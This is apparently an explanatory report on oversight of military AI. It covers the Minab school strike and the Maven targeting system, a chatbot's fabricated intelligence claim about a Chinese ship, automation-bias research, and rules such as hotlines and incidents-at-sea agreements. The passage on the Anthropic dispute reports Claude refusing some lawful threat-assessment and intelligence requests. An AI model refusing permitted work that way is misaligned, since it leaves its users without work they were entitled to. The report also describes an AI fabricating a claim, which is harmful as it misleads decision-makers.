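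An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. The error therefore went uncorrected for about seven more years.

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. This time they did much of the work in minutes with Maven, the Palantir system that combines more than 150 sources of data. The site in Minab was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

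Several kinds of specialist, including intelligence analysts, satellite image experts, lawyers and commanders, normally review a target before anyone fires. In this case, they failed to correct the record they started with. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence.

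The Pentagon had teams that worked to prevent harm to civilians, partly by mapping where civilians were, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams' staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the inquiry's officials could not say whether one would have saved the school.

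The number of targets would have made mistakes more likely even if every reviewer had been as careful as before. Suppose 1 record in 100 is dangerously out of date (the numbers are invented):

| Targets | Outdated records | Share that reviewers catch | Outdated records they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000, with less time for each | 10 | 50% | 5 |

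With ten times as many targets and less time to check each one, the reviewers miss 25 times as many bad records. The last list contains five places that nobody should attack, though a commander might be satisfied to hear that 99.5 per cent of its targets are sound.

### Was AI to blame?

People blamed AI for the school strike almost at once. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. Officials from the inquiry later listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old data, haste and staff cuts.

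These views can be reconciled. AI did not create the false record, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, published in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack. But Maven helped those people get through far more targets in far less time, and some of them apparently thought it was checking the data for them.

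According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the software gave the right warning and people overrode it, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

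Both accounts could be true, since different people may have used different parts of the system, but they suggest different remedies. Staff who wait for a warning that their software was never designed to give need to understand the software better, while those who see the warning and carry on need more time or a commander willing to abandon a target.

The strike could have happened without AI. A team working without it would have started from the same false record, and Americans have made similar mistakes before. In August 2021, long before Maven became central to their targeting, they misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and former head of the Pentagon's original Maven project, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades,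 and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it, as The Decoder reported. But a team without AI would have been slower and could not have prepared so many targets in the time available. It would have had to choose, and it might have looked harder at the targets it chose.

The US government has been slow to give its own answer. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, a California television station, and an official blamed the delay since then on the need to examine failures going back years. By late September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility or disclosed what part AI played. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that top officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections, while the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing.

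Most of the evidence about AI's role therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may be more comfortable blaming a tool than their colleagues. Palantir, which denies that there is any evidence against its software, also has an interest in the matter. The evidence about the old record is much better, because anyone can buy the satellite images. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

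### Why do people miss a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People may follow a machine's wrong advice, as the analyst did with the chatbot's answer about the ship. They may also overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as some of Central Command's staff seem to have done before the strike on Minab.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice that supposedly came from a person or from AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's supposed competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

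If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to a new tool could make them worse at checking it by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. This is only a reasonable guess, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. It does fit what several of CNN's sources said, and using a chatbot every day does not necessarily teach someone when it fails. According to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the story, the sources thought that young analysts, who are used to these tools, were more likely to trust them without asking enough questions.

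Experience in the job itself helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
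|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans when given a bad suggestion. These numbers exaggerate the harm a little, because the good suggestions probably helped the radiologists, who might have scored below 80 per cent on their own. But the radiologists could always check the suggestion against the scan in front of them, an advantage that most readers of the ship report lacked.

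Chatbots may add to the problem because their explanations are so fluent. Defense One (2026) described Wharton business school research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and even accept results they know are wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and strengthens their existing beliefs.

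This could matter a great deal in intelligence work, where a question often suggests its own answer, as when an analyst asks whether a cargo could be part of a nuclear programme. Nobody has published what the analyst asked about the Chinese ship, so we can't tell whether this happened there. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from following their gut feelings, which they need to spot rare exceptions. A report that could lead American troops to board a Chinese ship is the kind of rare case where a hunch might help.

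Reviewers also get bored when they find few mistakes, so a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors reach a commander. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 reports and its reviewers catch 80, leaving 20. A better version makes only 30 mistakes, but its reviewers find so little wrong that they stop looking carefully and catch only nine, leaving 21. If the tool improved until it made only ten mistakes, at most ten would remain even if nobody checked.

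In a serious crisis, leaders may decide to do without some human checks. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran crisis wargames with 580 players, varying whether a team's nuclear command system was vulnerable to cyberattack and whether the team could attack the enemy's. Fear for their own systems encouraged players to give launch authority to lower commanders or to automate it, but did not push them into using nuclear weapons first. The games were about hacking rather than AI advice, but a government that feared a faster enemy could have the same motive to delegate or automate launch authority.

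### Why more reviewers may not help

Adding more reviewers is an obvious remedy for one careless reviewer. If three people each catch 80 per cent of errors and work independently, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). One reviewer working alone would miss 20 per cent, which is 25 times as many.

The calculation fails if all three people rely on the same machine-made report, because an error that the first cannot see in the report may also be hidden from the other two. If they all miss the same errors, 20 per cent get through, the same share as with one person checking.

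Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose some errors are hidden, meaning nobody could find them just by reading the report. A false statement about a ship's cargo might be hidden if the rest of the report is consistent with it. Suppose also that each reviewer still catches 80 per cent of all errors, and that a reviewer's chance of catching an error that isn't hidden doesn't depend on whether the other reviewers catch it.

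| Share of errors that are hidden | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by all of three | Missed by all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a tenth of the errors are hidden, the last seven reviewers add almost nothing. One person who checks the original intelligence can do much more. If that person catches 80 per cent of errors, hidden or not, adding that person to the first three reviewers cuts the share of errors that gets through from 10.1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

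Extra reviewers could even do harm, because people who know that two colleagues will also check a report may check it less carefully. If this reduces each person's chance of catching an error from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or nearly 22 per cent. A single reviewer who felt fully responsible would miss it 20 per cent of the time. The captain of the USS Sides made a related mistake in 1988, when he correctly judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat but assumed that the crew of the Vincennes knew better.

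An experiment on pilots' tasks suggests that this worry is realistic. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two in a flight simulation where automated aids sometimes failed. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to follow a wrong instruction or to miss an event that the aids had not announced. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Adding a second person or training people about the bias may therefore do little in cases like Minab, where the danger lay in something nobody had flagged.

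The school strike resembles the bottom row of the table. Specialists with different skills reviewed the target in many stages, but if they all accepted the classification in the database, their reviews gave little protection against an error in it. A lawyer can correctly judge that a Revolutionary Guard base is a lawful target and still approve an attack on a school that the database has misclassified as one.

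### How much is human approval worth?

Critics of military AI often argue that human approval is not enough, because a hurried person who sees only the machine's conclusion will nearly always agree with it. Minab is evidence for this argument. Admiral Cooper pointed out that a person had the final say there, but that did not protect the children in the school.

Yet people did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship. If the software had been able to send the boarding teams by itself, people might not have checked the evidence one last time. The officials found the error without special technology and had the authority to call off the operation even with aircraft in the air.

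Several differences between the cases may explain the different results. The boarding was a single operation that took time to prepare. It was bound to anger a powerful country, so it attracted attention from people who could cancel it. The school was one of more than a thousand targets in a plan that depended on speed and surprise, and nothing in its record made it stand out. Somebody went back to the underlying intelligence on the ship, but in Minab the evidence needed to correct the school's record was in another system.

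This is moderately encouraging about the risk of war between major powers. The acts most likely to start a war, such as boarding a rival's ship or bombing its territory, are few and conspicuous in peacetime, and officials have good reasons to double-check them. It is less encouraging about the smaller judgements that lead up to such acts. Many readers had already accepted the error about the ship by the time the officials caught it, and the officials might never have rechecked a similar report that raised suspicion of China but didn't propose a dramatic operation.

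We can't tell from these two cases how often people catch AI's mistakes. A false report that leads to a boarding or a child's death will probably be discovered eventually, but one that only makes a government slightly more hostile to its rival may stay on file as fact. One success is also weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable, especially when nobody outside the military knows what the safeguard was. The conditions that seem to have helped with the ship could also disappear in a crisis. If commanders had to judge a hundred urgent reports about Chinese forces in a day, they would be working much more like the people who approved the targets in Iran.

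## What can oversight within one country do?

People are more likely to catch an AI's mistake when they have time, access to the original evidence and the authority to stop an operation. A government can give its own officers all three without any rival's agreement. It can also act earlier, by choosing which systems to buy and what to let them do.

In January 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" to encourage experiments and remove bureaucratic barriers. In a memo that Hindustan Times quoted, his department planned to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". Removing the barriers that only waste time need not weaken oversight, provided that somebody knows which checks prevent accidents.

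### Testing in realistic conditions

Good tests could reveal that a system fails in conditions its designers did not expect, as Patriot did over Kuwait. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. But the directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a chatbot that helps an analyst write reports.

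Snow and camouflage can make AI targeting much less accurate. According to Pentagon data in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts were right 84 per cent of the time, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Maven may have improved since then. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Testing a system on uncamouflaged vehicles in summer would not reveal either problem.

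Rare failures are hard to rule out. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less often than 3 times in *n*. To show that it causes an accident in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 successes in a row. They could only do that in simulation, which may repeat the designers' wrong assumptions. Every software update also makes the failure rate uncertain again.

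Testing takes weeks or months, but it causes no delay in a crisis. It clearly finds faults, but getting someone to fix them is harder. Before 2003, nobody fixed the faults that testing had found in the main American friend-or-foe system.

### Limits on what a system may do unasked

Limits on the use of autonomous weapons can keep an AI system's mistake from leading to an attack before a person has checked the system's output. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, except for certain types, such as weapons that defend ships and bases under human supervision. A weapon must also stop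 or request operator input if it can't finish its task within the time and area its commander intended.

These rules are changing. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of one group developing uncrewed systems from $225 million to $55 billion, and said the directive was not designed for that pace. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reported that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy. A new version was therefore due in early September and may already have replaced the 2023 text.

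The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both could be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future. Outsiders can't easily check this because the latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

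How much the delay caused by a limit matters depends on the task. Michael's example was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. An officer who took 30 seconds to approve the shot would use up a third of that time. The same delay would make no difference to boarding a ship, which takes hours to prepare.

Britain's published rules are broader. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to all military AI, so it would cover an analyst's chatbot as well as a missile. It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each main part of the ministry. Britain rejects weapons that would attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. There is no public evidence on whether these rules reduce mistakes by British forces.

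### Labels on AI-assisted intelligence

Adding a label to the report on the Chinese ship would have taken seconds, and the first reader could have learned from it that a chatbot had helped write the report.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN there is no single standard for checking information produced by AI, and that different parts of the government use different systems under different rules. The Maritime Executive adds that the armed services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

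The best evidence about labels suggests that people may ignore them. Senior commanders were among those who disregarded warnings about old target records in Iran, according to CNN's sources in SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Those warnings were about the age of the information, but readers in a hurry could ignore an AI label just as easily.

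Labels also become less useful when most reports carry them. Suppose analysts use AI for 60 of every 100 reports, often only to tidy the wording. A commander would then learn very little from an "AI-assisted" label. He would know which reports to check if the label instead marked only the three whose main claim no person had compared with the original evidence.

### Independent confirmation before using force

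A second source can reveal an error that nobody could find by rereading the first report. American forces had already come to rely on several intelligence sources and to confirm that a target was military before approving a strike, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Albergotti reported that reviewers would normally also recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

After the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing old targets. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had already caught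 some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes work, because nobody has published how many errors Maven caught, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who finds a mistake must get someone else to fix it, which did not happen with the Minab record. A program that rereads the same wrong record does not provide an independent check. Public information is more useful, because the school had a website. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against services such as Google Maps.

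The extra work such a check creates may be tolerable. In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 targets have dangerously old records, and hurried reviewers catch only five. A map check flags 8 of the 10, along with 5 per cent of the other 990, so analysts must examine about 58 cases. At half an hour per case, ten analysts would finish in about three hours. If the two checks fail independently, one bad record gets through instead of five.

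A three-hour delay matters to a commander who wants surprise, and a warning he can dismiss in a second may not delay him at all. To make such warnings effective, the armed forces could require someone to record a reason before approving a flagged target. They could also assign these approvals to people whose success doesn't depend on the length of the target list. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did some of this until the Trump administration ended their programme in 2025, as Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts it had cut, according to SAN.

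### Could a circuit breaker stop a flash war?

American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. During the flash crash of May 2010, a different safeguard paused the main futures market in Chicago for only five seconds, and prices there began to recover. The pause gave people and programs time to detect that prices had become absurd.

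A military version would make software wait for an officer after a sudden change. This is meant for cases where two systems work as designed but provoke each other. In the earlier example, two border programs each keep a quarter more drones than they count on the other side. Suppose one country's program needs an officer's permission to go above 20. It sends 10 drones, and the rival sends 12 or 13. The first program raises its number to about 16, and the rival goes to about 20. The first program's next step would be about 24, so it waits. The rival's program then has nothing new to react to and stops adding drones too.

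One country can therefore break such a loop without an agreement. But if the rival is preparing an attack rather than copying the first country's moves, waiting would leave the first country outnumbered. A safer rule might halt only moves towards the border and leave units free to defend themselves. The country would still have to decide whether to keep the threshold secret. If the rival knows the threshold, it can take advantage of the pause, but if it doesn't, it may not understand why the drones have stopped.

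Stock markets also show how a pause can backfire. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they twice closed the market for the day. Many people thought investors had rushed to sell because they feared the market was about to shut. Commanders who expected a pause might likewise hurry to move their forces before it began. There seems to be no public record of an armed force using an automatic pause in a real confrontation, so the case for one rests on the markets and on examples like the drones.

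### Logs and incident reports

A log records what a system received, what it produced and what people did next. It can help prevent a repeat of an accident, though not the first one. For example, the crew of the Vincennes remembered an aircraft descending, but investigators used the ship's tapes to show that it was not.

Automatic logging takes almost no time during an operation, though people need time afterwards to read the logs. The bigger obstacle is that officers may not want to report mistakes that could end their careers. The House of Representatives' defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could help a lot if it also collects near misses. An analyst who had read about earlier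 AI fabrications might have been more suspicious of the chatbot's claim about the ship.

### Legislators and inspectors

Outside scrutiny is mainly useful when an organisation knows about a fault but doesn't fix it. Officers have to spend time preparing for the scrutiny, but it doesn't delay decisions in battle.

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The committee version had paired incident reporting with a framework for deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), as part of a broader Senate effort (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).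 But on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its bill, partly because Democrats objected to the war with Iran. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). These provisions will not bind the Pentagon until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

Kelly's provision would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people already made the final decision to strike. Incident reporting might have helped more if someone had reported earlier cases of old records reaching the target list.

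Congress can also question the Pentagon, but it can't always get answers. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped to pick the school and whether a person had checked the target. Six months later the government had still not published its findings. Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, might have pressed harder, but the administration had fired several of them. Hegseth has meanwhile put uncrewed systems under a manager who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). This may make it clearer who is responsible, but a manager whose main job is to deliver drones can't replace an inspector who can embarrass the department.

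### Can a supplier set the limits?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use". When Anthropic would not agree, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out this history.

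Anthropic argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon was also worried about reliability, arguing that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

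Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government under a law about sabotage by adversaries. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that openly enforcing a restriction was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

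Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

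A good argument for the Pentagon's position, which applies beyond this case, is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and that a soldier should not discover a supplier's policy during a battle. But 17 former national security officials told the court that punishing a company for its safeguards will discourage others from having any, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A supplier may also know better than its customer where its model fails.

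A limit set by one company seems a weak safeguard against accidental war. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists deals involving SpaceXAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the mistakes over the ship or the school, since people made the final decision in both cases. The limits would matter more if the armed forces began to let models attack by themselves and every capable supplier refused to help.

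### Does oversight hand the advantage to a rival?

The main objection to all these measures is that a rival with fewer checks will act first. This objection is serious when a delay of seconds matters, as it does for a crew under heavy missile attack.

The usual reply is that an unreliable system is itself a military weakness. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A force that can't trust its software may also switch it off when the software is most needed. But this reply is stronger for some systems than for others. In the hypothetical cases below, checking reduces the number of targets a force attacks in a day by a fifth.

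| Invented case | Targets attacked | Share that are correct | Correct targets hit | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system, no check | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| Unreliable system, with a check | 800 | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| Reliable system, no check | 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 10 |
| Reliable system, with a check | 800 | 99.9% | 799 | 1 |

The slower force hits more of the right targets when the system is unreliable, so it has no reason to skip the check. But if the system is reliable, checking means hitting 191 fewer correct targets to avoid nine mistakes. A commander who counts only targets would then drop the check, though it may still be well worth the delay if one of those mistakes could be hitting a school or a Chinese ship.

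Counting targets can mislead. American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month, but nearly nine months into the war Iran was still attacking American forces and ships. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This suggests that the number of targets hit was not what kept the United States from winning, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have worked better.

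Much of the conflict between speed and safety disappears if checks depend on how much time there is and what a mistake could lead to. If 10 of 1,000 decisions in a day involve another major power, checking each of those for an hour takes ten hours of staff time and doesn't delay the other 990. Someone planning to board a Chinese ship can nearly always wait an hour, but a crew facing a missile can't, so its protection has to come from tests that others ran and limits they set months before.

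## What can rival states agree on to stop an accident from spreading?

A country's own checks can make accidents rarer, but once an accident happens, its consequences depend largely on what the rival government believes. Washington and Moscow worked on this problem for much of the Cold War, and most current proposals for military AI borrow from the arrangements they tried. Diplomats call these arrangements confidence-building measures. They restrict few or no weapons and are meant to keep two governments from fighting over a misunderstanding.

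### A line between capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter between the American and Soviet leaders could take many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct line. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators had time to get the meaning right, and operators sent harmless test passages every hour to check that the line worked.

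The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Israel called the attack a mistake. Soviet commanders could easily have concluded from the flights that the United States was joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. The Soviet navy could see the aircraft for itself, and they did what Johnson had said they would.

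A government's claim that its drone malfunctioned is weak evidence of an accident, because it could be a lie. In a hypothetical set of 200 border intrusions, half are accidents and half are deliberate. Governments report 90 of the accidents over a hotline, and falsely claim an accident in 60 of the deliberate cases. Of the 150 claims, 60 are false, so a claim lowers the chance that an intrusion was deliberate only from 50 per cent to 40.

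Now suppose the owner also pulls its other drones back from the border. Governments do this after nine in ten honest reports but only one in ten false ones, because pulling back would spoil a planned attack. That leaves 81 honest reports and 6 false ones.

| What the drone's owner does | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Says it was an accident | 40% |
| Says so and visibly pulls back | 7% |
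| Stays silent, though it usually reports accidents | 80% |
| Stays silent, as it nearly always does | 53% |

(In the last row, the owner reports 20 of the accidents and claims that 10 of the deliberate cases were accidents.) A hotline is therefore most useful when the caller can point to something the other side can check. A government's silence is much more alarming if it normally calls.

China has often left American calls unanswered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary. Kurt Campbell, who advised President Biden on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.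 North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023.

The line between the Indian and Pakistani armies' heads of operations helps only when someone wants to talk. India did not use it to report its stray missile in 2022. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's head of operations used it to phone his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop the fighting.

### Rules for ships that meet

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two navies were harassing each other all over the world, and any of these encounters could have led to shooting.

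The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Its rules were concrete enough for a young officer to follow. Ships had to stay well clear of each other. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at the ships' bridges. Pilots could not practise attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them. Captains without a common language could use a table of signals to announce, for example, that they were about to launch aircraft. Each navy also had to warn sailors and pilots a few days before dangerous exercises.

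Naval officers from both sides met every year, alternating between the two capitals, to review the past year's incidents. They kept the meetings quiet and technical, and continued them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts had stopped.

American naval officials reported far fewer serious incidents after the 1972 agreement, but neither navy published a full count. Relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s, which might explain part of the fall. Two facts suggest the rules themselves helped. Incidents stayed less common in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible. And during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers despite the agreement, but neither side fired.

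The rules could not prevent a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea.

Admiral Crowe, who had reviewed the Vincennes case the year before, signed a wider agreement with the Soviet general staff in June 1989. The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covered all the armed forces. It dealt with troops or aircraft that strayed into the other side's territory, lasers that could blind people or damage equipment, interference with command networks, and movements in "special caution areas" that the two sides could declare together. It also gave commanders radio frequencies and standard phrases to resolve incidents on the spot. The Cold War ended so soon afterwards that there is little evidence of how much the agreement helped.

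The clause about command networks may matter more for drones than it did for crewed aircraft. If an enemy jams a drone's link, the drone may continue its mission and nobody can recall it, whereas a pilot who loses radio contact still knows roughly what their government wants.

### Why have similar rules worked less well elsewhere?

The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime consultation in 1998 and rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Dangerous encounters still continued, as CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) acknowledges.

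Soviet and American ships mostly met in open ocean, and each navy suffered from the other's harassment, so both gained when it stopped. China objects to American patrols near its coast however politely the Americans conduct them. If Chinese pilots fly close to make the patrols feel risky, as in Schelling's brinkmanship, a rule that makes the patrols safe defeats the pilots' purpose. Chinese officials have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The comparison is self-serving, but safer encounters don't always mean fewer accidents. If rules halve the chance of an accident in each encounter and the United States then flies twice as many patrols, the expected number of accidents stays the same.

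Rules can limit the damage even when they fail to prevent a clash. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020 and killed at least 24 people, mostly with clubs, stones and their hands. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 discouraged using firearms near the disputed border, and both armies generally kept to this. CNAS thinks the resulting habits probably reduced the number of deaths. A battle with rifles and artillery would have been much harder for either government to contain.

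### Could drones follow rules of the road?

CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet foreign forces, share information about where they plan to send them, and open a line for questions during an incident. An older model is prize law, which governed how warships and privateers could stop and seize other ships. Their captains could not receive orders for months, so governments needed rules that captains could follow without supervision.

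A Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. The United States called the drone its sovereign property, while China said it had removed an unknown object to protect shipping. An agreement could at least have settled in advance whether a navy may pick up another navy's drone and whom it should contact before doing so.

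The 1972 agreement would need some rewriting for software. It required ships to stay "well clear" but set no minimum distance, because the right distance depends on the weather, the ships' speed and what they are doing, and officers could judge this for themselves. A programmer needs a more exact rule. Software can follow a 500-metre limit perfectly, but a hostile state can keep its drones at 501 metres without breaking the rule.

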